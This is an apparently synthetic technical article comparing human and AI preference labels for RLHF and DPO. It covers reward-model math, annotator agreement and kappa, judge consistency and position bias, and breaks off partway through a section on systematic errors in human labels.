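# Human and AI preference labels: noise, bias and how to choose between them

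## Preference labels, and what noise and bias mean in them

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a judge considered better. The prompt, the two responses and the label together make a preference pair. Developers use these pairs to tune a language model after its initial training on text, mainly for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is warranted. People gave the labels at first, but since 2022 language models have given a growing share of them at a small fraction of the price. Anyone who builds a preference dataset now has to decide which kind of labeler to use.

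A common view is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. Whether this is right depends on what "noise" and "bias" mean. Knowing how people use labels after recording them helps explain why either kind of error matters.

### From a preference pair to a trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method, known as RLHF, in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preference pairs and use them to fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they sample responses from the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to raise the scores. The language model being trained is called the policy.

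Fitting a reward model requires an assumption that links scores to choices. Most work borrows one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, apply it to a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the hidden true scores of the two responses, the chance that the first one wins is

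$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}} = \sigma(s_1 - s_2).$$

Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged.

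If the true gap between two responses' scores is 1, the formula predicts that 27% of labels will favor the lower-scoring response. The reward model can use that percentage to learn that the gap is 1 and not 5. Some of the apparent inconsistency in a set of labels is therefore information about how close the two responses are.

Let $r_\phi$ be the reward model, $y_w$ the response that the label marks as better and $y_l$ the other one. The gap between their scores is $d = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$, and developers fit the reward model by minimizing the loss

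$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(d)\big].$$ A reward model that puts $y_w$ ahead by 2 pays a loss of about 0.13 on that pair. If it puts $y_w$ behind by 2, it pays about 2.13.

The last step trains the policy $\pi_\theta$ to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model from the first step:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

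The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized. The penalty is needed because a reward model is only accurate on responses like those in its training data. It also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. The penalized objective has a known solution:

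$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, so nobody can use the formula as it stands. But one can solve it for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. With $h_\theta(y) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ as the score that the policy implies for a response $y$, the loss is

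$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big)\big].$$

Each update in direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. Pairs get more weight when the policy's implied scores contradict the label, so a wrong label gets a large weight if the policy had already ranked the pair correctly.

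Both losses treat the label only as a fact about which response ranks higher. Neither has a term for who gave the label or how sure that labeler was, unless developers add one.

### How people give labels

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the early large collections of preference labels, made at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a model about any text task they liked. At each turn they saw two candidate replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke harmful output and picked the more harmful reply. The interface also recorded the strength of each preference, but the researchers dropped comparisons with the weakest rating and treated all the others as binary choices of equal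 weight.

The researchers deliberately gave the workers little guidance. Workers mostly applied their own sense of "helpful" and "harmful", and the researchers hoped that data from a varied crowd would be as good as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. They selected workers who wrote well, assuming that those people would also judge well. Workers turned out to agree with the researchers about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers had told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies with web addresses that did not work.

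Other teams have controlled the process more tightly. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), on comparisons from labelers who had pages of written instructions for ranking responses. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), the InstructGPT team also screened labelers by how well they agreed with the researchers. This screening should reduce disagreement, but it also pulls the labels toward the researchers' taste, which helps only if the labels are meant to capture that taste.

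NVIDIA's open HelpSteer datasets use a more elaborate procedure. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five annotators judge each pair independently and justify their choice in a sentence or two. The team removes any pair for which an annotator found neither response valid, then averages the three scores that agree most and rounds to the nearest whole number. For the earlier *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), whose guidelines steered annotators toward substance, the team checked what annotators attended to by having a language model sort their written reasons by the factors they mentioned. Factors close to the dataset's own quality criteria, such as correctness, appeared in 90.1% of the reasons, stylistic factors in 5.9%, and factors to do with matching the user's views or wording in 1.4%. The team takes this as evidence that the guidelines worked. That may be right, but annotators swayed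 by tidy formatting may not mention it or even be aware of it.

The rating scale also affects the labels. *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from Lambert's course, contrasts the five-point scale with a tie in the middle, as on the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, with the eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work, which had no middle. Without a middle option, a labeler who sees no difference between two responses has to choose a side. Some will choose at random, which adds noise, and others will rely on a cue such as length, which adds bias. Almost all teams, whichever scale they use, reduce the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

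### How a language model gives labels

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), also at Anthropic, gave part of this work to a model in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm, so they wrote 16 short principles for a model to judge responses by instead. Under one of these, the judge should pick the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". For each pair, they drew a principle at random and put it into a prompt with the conversation and the two responses, marked (A) and (B). They took the probabilities that the judge assigned to the two options, rescaled them to sum to one, and used them as the label, which might be 0.7 for (A) and 0.3 for (B). These soft labels led to much better results than labels rounded to 0 or 1, which the researchers attributed to the probabilities being fairly well calibrated.

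They also had the judge write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning usually ended by naming a winner, which pushed the probabilities close to 0% or 100% even when the case was unclear. They therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Without this limit, the trained policies learned to give more extreme responses. On a separate test of 438 comparisons, averaging over five samples of reasoning improved accuracy slightly further.

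Drawing one of 16 principles for each pair made the resulting reward model more robust than using the same principle throughout. A plausible reason is that each principle's wording has its own bias, which affects the whole dataset when only one principle is used. Using 16 turns some of that bias into variation from pair to pair.

*Constitutional AI* gave this kind of training its name, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), but its labels for helpfulness still came from people. According to Lambert's chapter *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, in his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, AI labels became more widely used once models of the GPT-4 class proved reliable enough as judges. The judge now more commonly explains its reasoning before selecting an answer. A 2026 statistical survey, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports results in which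 RLAIF matched RLHF on summarization and dialogue.

A judge's choice between two responses can change when they swap places. The usual way to correct for this is to ask in both orders and combine the answers, and *HRLAIF* (2024) includes a step to remove the effect when a model labels pairs. Without such a correction, a judge that prefers the first position makes errors in both directions if each pair appears in random order, but consistently favors one model if that model's responses always come first.

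The other refinement is repeated voting. When the judge's probabilities are not available, *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) has the judge compare the same two responses several times, and uses the share of comparisons a response wins to estimate the judge's probability of preferring it. More votes bring the share closer to that probability, but they don't correct any difference between the judge's preferences and people's.

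### Synthetic prompts, synthetic responses, synthetic labels

People call a preference dataset "synthetic" if a language model produced its prompts, its responses or its labels, so a dataset can be synthetic in one respect and human in another. *Constitutional AI* used 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, which had human prompts and human labels but responses written by models. It also used 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, for which models produced all the responses and labels and about three quarters of the prompts.

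We may learn little about labels from an experiment that compares "human data" with "synthetic data", because the prompts and responses can differ too. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) took 155,577 pairs from two public Chatbot Arena releases, kept every prompt and response, and replaced only the human label with a judge's. If training on the two versions gives different results, the labels are the cause. The two labels matched on 68% of the pairs.

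Some pairs need neither a person nor an AI judge to label them. Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a description of the ocean in all lowercase. A model writes one response with the lowercase instruction and another without it, and the first is labeled as better. A few lines of code can check the result. This works only when the better response has a property that code can detect, and most preference data exists because there is no such property.

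### Noise and bias depend on a target

Noise and bias are errors relative to a target preference, which is the judgement the labels are supposed to estimate. The target might be the judgement of the average user or of an informed expert, and we have to name it before we can call a label noisy or biased.

Take one pair with responses A and B. Let $t$ be the probability that the target prefers B, and $q$ the probability that a labeler picks B on any one occasion. If a team averages $m$ independent labels, the expected squared error of the average is

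$$(q - t)^2 + \frac{q(1-q)}{m}.$$

The first term is the squared bias, which does not depend on $m$. The second is noise, which shrinks as labels accumulate.

Suppose a user has asked whether two common medicines are safe to take together. Response A is short and correct. Response B is longer and warmer but contains a mistake that a pharmacist would catch. Forty percent of ordinary users prefer B, while pharmacists always prefer A. A team draws annotators at random from ordinary users, and one of them picks B.

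If the target is the average user, then $t = q = 0.4$, and the annotator's disagreement with the majority is noise. The share choosing B will typically miss 40% by about 15 percentage points with ten annotators and by about 1.5 with a thousand. If the target is the pharmacist, then $t = 0$, and the same label is part of a bias, because hiring more annotators brings the share closer to 40% instead of zero. A majority vote would still choose A. But if 60% of users preferred B, adding annotators would make the vote more likely to choose B, which is the wrong answer for the pharmacist.

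A judge that always picks A has no noise on this pair. Its bias is zero measured against the pharmacist and 40 points measured against the average user. So a judge can count as biased because it is better informed than the people it is compared with.

Anthropic's earlier human data came from workers who judged harm alone. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues think this produced many labels favoring evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For their new tests, they told workers to prefer the response that engaged with the question when two responses were equally harmless. A label favoring the evasive reply in such a pair could be right under the old instruction but is an error under the new one, and these errors go in the same direction across many pairs.

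Most training sets have only one label per pair, so the averaging happens across pairs, inside the reward model or the policy. It then matters whether the errors share a pattern. *DeDPO* (2026), a paper on image generators, compared two sets of labels for one set of image pairs, each matching the human labels 80% of the time. A Qwen vision-language model produced the first set, and the researchers made the second by flipping 20% of the human labels at random. The random errors have no common pattern, but the researchers found identifiable patterns in the Qwen model's errors, and a model trained on those labels can learn them.

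This also means that self-consistency, how often a labeler repeats its answer on the same pair, measures only part of the noise. A judge could give the same answer every time and still make mistakes that are unrelated across pairs, and in a large dataset those mistakes would behave like noise.

### Lambert's rule of thumb

Lambert's chapter on synthetic data has the best-known statement of the contrast between human and AI preference data. He calls human data "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic preference data "low-noise and high-bias". In his account, human data is harder to collect and filter, but the signal is very reliable once that work is done. AI feedback is easier to start with, but it can have unintended second-order effects on the model because its bias is systematic. He advises beginners to try AI feedback first and says larger operations will probably come to include human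 feedback.

Lambert gives no measurements and cites no studies to support the rule. He observes that companies treat human preference data as a major competitive advantage, even though academic work finds that AI labels perform about as well. That is some evidence that human labels are valuable, but it doesn't show that their value comes from low bias. Lambert mentions finer control over a product's behavior as another possible reason, and says that nobody has studied it. The chapter also cites work showing that language models are inconsistent evaluators, which is hard to reconcile with calling their labels "low-noise".

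The rule has spread all the same. It appears in the publisher's summary of the chapter, Manning's *Synthetic Data*, and *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) has it in a table comparing RLHF with RLAIF, as something "often described". Technical work builds it into the setup. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) treats human evaluation as unbiased but noisy in small samples, and evaluation by a model as biased. Xia and colleagues define bias as any difference between the judge's probability of preferring a response and the human one. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, work out the expected squared error in a single training step, and two special cases of their formula put the rule into symbols:

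$$\text{human labels only: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{AI labels only: } B^2 + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}$$

There are $n$ human labels and $N$ AI labels, and $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ measure how much single examples of each kind vary. $B$ is the distance between the direction in which AI labels push the model on average and the direction in which human labels would push it, so adding more AI labels does not remove $B^2$.

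The setup has no bias term for human labels because it takes human judgement as the truth. This is reasonable when the goal is to match the people who give the labels, but it cannot support the claim that human labels have little bias, because it rules out human bias by definition.

The rule is really four claims, and any of them could fail while the others hold:

- Human noise is high. To test this, one asks the same person about the same pair twice, and asks several people about it. Disagreement between people is noise if the target is their average. If the target is each user's own preference, part of it is real difference.
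- Human bias is low. This needs a target that someone has measured apart from the annotators, such as verified facts or expert judgement.
- AI noise is low. The judge has to see the same pair again, in the other order and under reworded instructions. A single run at a fixed setting will look more stable than the judge is.
- AI bias is high. Here one looks for features, such as length, that predict where the judge departs from the target. "High" is a comparison, so the same test has to go to human labels on the same pairs.

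## Measuring noise in human and AI labels

Noise shows up when one asks for the same judgement again, but each way of asking again measures something different:

- Show the same labeler the same pair, with nothing changed. A person may answer differently out of inattention or indecision, and a language model because it picks its words by random sampling. People may remember their earlier answer, so the repeat should come much later. With a model, the operator has to switch off caching, or the system will return the stored answer.
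- Show the pair to other labelers. The answers now also vary with taste, knowledge and each labeler's reading of the instructions.
- Swap the two responses. A labeler who judges only the content will pick the same response again, while one who follows position will pick the other response.
- Reword the instructions without changing their meaning. Any extra changes come from wording that nobody meant to matter.

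The last three tests also count the answers that would change on a plain repeat. If a judge changes 10% of its answers on a plain repeat and 30% when the responses are swapped, only about 20 percentage points come from the order.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two labelers, or two rounds of labeling, choose the same response. Two people flipping coins would reach 50%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

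$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeler chooses each answer. If both labelers pick the first response half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is $2p_o - 1$, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.6.

Correcting for chance matters most when one answer dominates. In a validation exercise for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a model should use what it remembers about a user, annotators agreed on 99.5% of 200 items but had a kappa of zero. One annotator must have given the same answer every time, in which case chance alone predicts 99.5% agreement. Randomly ordering the two responses prevents this problem in preference data, because neither position should then win much more than half the time.

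Datasets with graded answers, such as "slightly better" and "much better", usually come with a quadratic-weighted kappa, which counts a three-step disagreement nine times as much as a one-step disagreement. These values are not comparable with plain kappa or percentage agreement.

Agreement figures also depend on whether they include ties. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons with human labels, and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Claude Opus 4.6 matched people 85% of the time but had a kappa of 0.49. Chance correction explains only part of that gap, since 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if the two answers were equally common. The rest probably comes from ties, because the 85% excludes every pair that people called a tie, while the kappa apparently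 includes them.

### What 63% agreement implies

Later papers on label noise often cite the 63% agreement between crowdworkers and researchers that Bai and colleagues reported for Anthropic's 2022 data. With balanced labels, that is a kappa of 0.26. We can also ask how often each labeler must have been right to produce it. Suppose that every pair has one right answer, that each labeler finds it with probability $p$, and that labelers make mistakes independently. Two labelers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

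$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.63 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.755$$

So each labeler is right about 75.5% of the time. A majority of three is right when all three or exactly two of them are right, which has probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 0.85$. The same calculation for five labelers gives about 90%.

These estimates assume that researchers and crowdworkers are equally accurate, which may not be true. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, the workers would be right only 66% of the time, and a majority vote of five workers would be right 78% of the time. The estimates also rest on about 320 comparisons, which Bai and colleagues suspect were unrepresentative because their reward model did several points worse on them than on the full test set.

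The assumption that labelers err independently is a bigger problem. Pairs differ in difficulty, but the calculation treats them all alike. Suppose instead that 26% of pairs are so clear that everyone agrees, and the other 74% are toss-ups. Two labelers would again agree 63% of the time ($0.26 + 0.74 \times 0.5$), but voting would not improve accuracy, because everyone already agrees on the clear pairs and the majority's choice on a toss-up is still random. Labelers also share mistakes, and voting reinforces any that most of them make. On some pairs, people want different things, so there is no shared right answer.

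Data from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI project in which labelers compared summaries, allow a rough check of the simple model. Labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, which under the model implies that each is right 83% of the time. If researchers were equally accurate, a majority of three labelers should agree with a researcher about 78% of the time. In the project, agreement with a researcher rose from 72% for a single labeler to 77% for a majority of three. This is close to the prediction and well above the 72% we would expect if every pair were either obvious or a toss-up. But the check cannot detect mistakes that labelers and researchers share, since both groups would count them as right answers.

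### Agreement in the main human datasets

Papers on the larger human datasets report agreement in different ways. The summarization project and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, give raw percentages. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) and the later papers on NVIDIA's HelpSteer data give quadratic-weighted kappas. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the same measure for HelpSteer2, with its discarded annotations restored, and for MultiPref, a 2024 dataset that keeps every annotator's answer.

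| Labels | Comparison | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Between labelers | 72% | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* |
| InstructGPT | Between training labelers | 72.6% | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* |
| InstructGPT | Between labelers who gave no training data | 77.3% | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* |
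| HelpSteer2 helpfulness ratings | Initial, then final | κ 0.465, then 0.791 | Wang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2 preferences | Raw, then filtered | κ 0.489, then 0.878 | *HelpSteer2-Preference* |
| HelpSteer3 preferences | Filtered | κ 0.890 | *HelpSteer3-Preference* |
| HelpSteer2, preferences inferred from ratings | Unfiltered | κ 0.389 | Zhang and colleagues |
| MultiPref | Unfiltered | κ 0.268 | Zhang and colleagues |

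In the summarization project, agreement depended heavily on which summaries were compared. Agreement between labelers and researchers ranged from about 65%, when the least proficient labelers judged the hardest comparisons, to about 85%. Researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time on one common type of comparison and about 95% of the time on cases they had discussed. By discussing cases, the researchers may have corrected oversights, but they may also have learned each other's tastes.

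The InstructGPT team screened its training labelers but not a second group, whose members still agreed with each other slightly more often. This is weak evidence against screening because the two groups may not have judged comparable outputs. It does suggest that labelers can reach 70–80% agreement without being screened.

The high kappas in the HelpSteer rows come largely from filtering. For HelpSteer2, at least three annotators rated each response, and two more joined if those three disagreed strongly. The team kept the three ratings that agreed most, and its contractor removed annotators who often disagreed with others. The team then dropped about 10% of the samples because their ratings were still too far apart. In total, about half of all annotations were thrown out. The preference version used similar steps, and the biggest rise in kappa, from 0.489 to 0.843, came from keeping the three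 closest answers and dropping pairs with a wide spread.

Keeping only the answers that agree most raises agreement whether or not it raises accuracy. Suppose five annotators choose between two responses by flipping coins. At least three of them must give the same answer, so keeping the three that agree most yields perfect agreement on random labels. The HelpSteer scales have more than two points, which weakens the effect, and some of the rise in agreement in HelpSteer2 came from clearer guidelines. Still, 0.89 mostly describes agreement among the labels that were kept. The raw figures of 0.39 to 0.49 are a better guide to how much people agree when they judge the same pair, and even those come from paid annotators with detailed guidelines.

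HelpSteer2 also shows how kappa can fall when ratings hardly vary. The initial kappa for coherence was 0.169, far below the kappa for helpfulness. Nearly all the responses were coherent, with an average rating of 3.6 out of 4, so even small differences between annotators lowered kappa a lot.

### Careless errors and real disagreement

All these human figures compare different people, so they mix careless errors with real differences in what people want. Collecting more labels will correct the careless errors, but using the majority label hides the real differences.

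Zhang and colleagues tried to separate them by reading the pairs. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed on which response was better, and left out cases where everyone had at most a slight preference. By this standard, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Three of the researchers then took 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and assigned each pair every cause that seemed to apply.

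Verbosity was the most common cause, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. One MultiPref prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the annotators had to choose between a 356-word list of considerations and a 53-word answer. Formatting came up in 20% and 32% of cases, and ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%. In MultiPref, 20% of cases involved two refusals with different wording. Errors in the responses, such as made-up facts, contributed to 14% and 24% of cases.

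The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences. I find that plausible for length and format, but their method cannot establish it. They inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators, and agreed only moderately with each other about them (a kappa just under 0.6). Two responses can differ in length even when the disagreement arose because someone clicked the wrong button. The "errors" category covers pairs where a response contained a mistake, which an annotator could miss or could notice and forgive, so it does not count careless labels.

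To test directly whether annotators disagree because of noise or because their preferences differ, researchers could show them the same pairs again some weeks later. If annotators repeat their own answers and still differ from each other, the difference is real. Without such repeats, the evidence is indirect, and some of it supports each explanation.

Some labels are plainly wrong. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's labels and found that, for about 25% of the training pairs, the models on average scored the rejected response higher. In one such pair, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the labeler chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sound advice, which is hard to explain as a difference in taste. But reward models learn what most labels have in common, so this method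 would also flag minority tastes as errors.

The InstructGPT team split its labelers into five groups and trained reward models on the labels from four groups at a time. The models predicted the remaining group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The small difference suggests that the groups mostly shared the preferences the models could learn.

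In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts labeled every pair, so the two groups can be compared. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts gave different answers on 50.1% of pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where both experts agreed with each other and both crowdworkers did too, the two groups still picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. This doesn't show that experts and crowdworkers want different things, because noise alone could produce it. If all four shared one right answer and each independently found it 75.5% of the time, two unanimous groups would contradict each other in about 17% of cases.

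### Repeating, rewording and replacing the judge

How often a language model repeats its answer depends on its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. A test at temperature 0 shows that the software is nearly deterministic, but not whether the judge was close to choosing the other response.

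Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to compare each of 29 pairs 50 times at temperature 1, with the order within each pair randomized. On average, 13.6% of votes differed from the majority for that pair. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but about a quarter of the pairs exceeded 20%. It took 11 votes for the majority to match the 50-vote majority 95% of the time. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, so ordinary data should be easier to judge. The figures also include position effects, because the order varied.

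A departure rate understates how often two single votes conflict. With a departure rate of 14%, two votes disagree about 24% of the time ($2 \times 0.14 \times 0.86$). This pairwise rate is the right one to compare with human agreement rates, and by this measure small judges look less consistent on close pairs than the term "low-noise" suggests.

In Yagubyan's test, which used only ten questions, rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases. Jha kept the prompt's wording and the temperature fixed and asked one judge to return its answer as a bare number instead of inside a short piece of structured text. The answers in the two formats matched on only 47.2% of 500 pairs. Among the changes, 146 went from response A to response B and three went the other way. Random noise would have produced roughly equal numbers, so the output format had added a bias that repeating the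 same prompt would never have revealed.

Replacing the judge with another model tests for quirks of a particular model. Yagubyan's two judges reached the same majority verdict 76% of the time (a kappa of 0.51), even after 50 votes each had removed most of the sampling noise. Both models came from one company, so unrelated judges may agree less often.

### Position preference

Swapping the responses gives two quite different statistics. The flip rate is the share of pairs where the judge's preferred response changes. The position lean is how far the judge's overall rate of choosing the first position departs from 50%. If we leave ties aside, the two have a simple relation:

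$$\text{position lean} = \frac{|F - S|}{2}$$

$F$ is the share of pairs where the judge picks the first position in both orders, and $S$ is the share where it picks the second position in both. The flip rate is $F + S$, so a judge can flip often without favoring either position overall if $F$ and $S$ are equal.

Measurements on three models released in early 2026 show why the distinction matters. Norman and colleagues measured the lean on MT-Bench. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in model responses, reports how often a verdict changed after a swap. This rate includes changes to or from a tie and is averaged over six criteria in each of two conditions.

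| Judge | Position lean, MT-Bench | Changed verdicts, advertising responses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 points | 30–32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 points | 27–28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 points | 21–28% |

The judge with the smallest lean changed its verdict most often, so a small lean doesn't guarantee stable labels. The table is not a ranking, because the tasks differ. Jha's three open models, also from 2026, reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of MultiPref pairs. Norman and colleagues had predicted that reasoning models would have leans below 5 points, but of the three they named (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2), only Gemini did.

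Some flips come from ordinary indecision rather than position-following, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) offers a way to tell them apart. A judge that picks its favored response with probability $p$ will flip with probability $2p(1-p)$, which never exceeds 50%. A judge that ignores content and picks the first position with probability $q$ will flip with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is never below 50%. A flip rate above 50% therefore requires some position-following. Below 50%, as with the Llama and Qwen judges in that study, the rate alone cannot show which caused the flips. Gemma's rate was above 50%, and if it ignored content, as the second formula assumes, it picked the first position about 88% of the time.

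The direction of position bias also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 pairs, and whichever came first in both orders for only one pair. The bias can also depend on the responses. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges called every pair of identical plain responses a tie in both orders, but order affected their verdicts when one response displayed citations. A test with identical responses could therefore miss the bias.

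People may have a position preference too. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators favored the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The paper could not determine whether position caused this or stronger models had supplied more of the second responses.

Randomizing the order of the responses for each vote turns a position preference into noise, which voting can reduce. Suppose response B is better, and a judge picks it 90% of the time when B comes first but only 40% of the time when B comes second. If B always comes second, adding votes lowers accuracy. The majority of five votes favors B 32% of the time, and the majority of 25 only 15%. If the order is random for each vote, the judge picks B 65% of the time, the average of 90% and 40%. The majority of five votes is then right 76% of the time, and the majority of 25 about 94%.

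The order within each pair has to change between votes. If a team draws one random order per pair and keeps it for all 25 votes, the result is right only about 58% of the time, because the order biases all the votes on that pair in the same direction.

Voting doesn't help with a pair on which the judge always follows position. As *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out, such a judge is right in exactly one of the two orders, so with random order the majority vote is right half the time, however many votes are collected. Many teams record these pairs as ties instead. That helps with some judges, but *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that it lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points on a set of deliberately misleading pairs, because it discarded correct verdicts along with wrong ones.

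### Self-consistency and agreement with people

If a judge picks response B with probability $q$, two of its votes on the pair agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. This probability doesn't depend on which response people prefer, so a judge that always picks the longer response would always agree with itself, whatever people thought of long responses. High self-consistency alone doesn't make a judge agree with people more often, but low self-consistency limits how often it can, because a judge that answers at random matches them only half the time.

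Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had repeat reliability of at least 0.95 but position leans of 19 and 12.5 points, respectively. By the relation above, at least 38% of Qwen's verdicts and 25% of Gemini's flipped when the responses changed places. Qwen's kappa with human labels on MT-Bench was 0.41.

Even judges that pass the swap test can disagree with people. On the pairs that each judge answered consistently in both orders, Jha's three judges matched the crowdworkers' majority 47% to 54% of the time and the experts' majority 43% to 47% of the time, with ties as a third possible answer. For this reason, *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), whose labeling judge was about 90% self-consistent, used separate human labels to validate its evaluation judge.

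Noise in human labels also limits how often any judge can agree with them. If each person is right 83% of the time, as the simple model implied for the summarization data, a perfect judge would match a single human label only 83% of the time. This may be why the 21 judges in Norman and colleagues' test all matched people on 79% to 85% of MT-Bench pairs. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, the same judges matched the labels on 65% to 96% of pairs.

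## Systematic errors in human labels

To test whether human labels have little bias, researchers need a standard that doesn't come from the annotators. They can get or approximate one in several ways.

One is to regress the labels on features of the responses. For each pair, the researchers record which response is longer, more confident, more truthful and so on. They code each feature $\phi_i$ as $+1$, $0$ or $-1$, and fit

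$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big).$$

If the coefficient for length is 0.24, the longer response wins 56% of the time when the other features are equal. A clear coefficient on a feature that should not matter suggests a bias, but the regression controls only for recorded features. Longer answers often contain more information, and if nobody recorded information, the length coefficient includes its effect.

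Researchers can also ask careful or expert judges to relabel a sample. If the judges correct the original labels about equally often in each direction, the errors were mostly noise, while corrections that mostly go one way suggest bias. Comparing groups of annotators shows whether the result depends on whom a team hires, but not which group is right. Including pairs with a known answer, such as a true claim and a false one, gives the clearest evidence, but only for questions whose answers someone can check.

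### Confident answers and missed mistakes

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how much different errors affect human ratings. Crowdworkers checked 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusals. A different group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. In a regression of the overall scores on the errors, refusals lowered the score most, while factual mistakes and misstatements of what the user had written lowered it much less. The second group rated outputs rather than choosing between two responses, but preference labels based on their ratings would often favor a wrong answer over a refusal.

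The regression counts only the errors that crowdworkers noticed. For a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make models answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and then checked a subset of 300 responses themselves. After they removed refusals, the rates of factual error were:

| Style of response | Errors according to crowdworkers | Errors according to the researchers |
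|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
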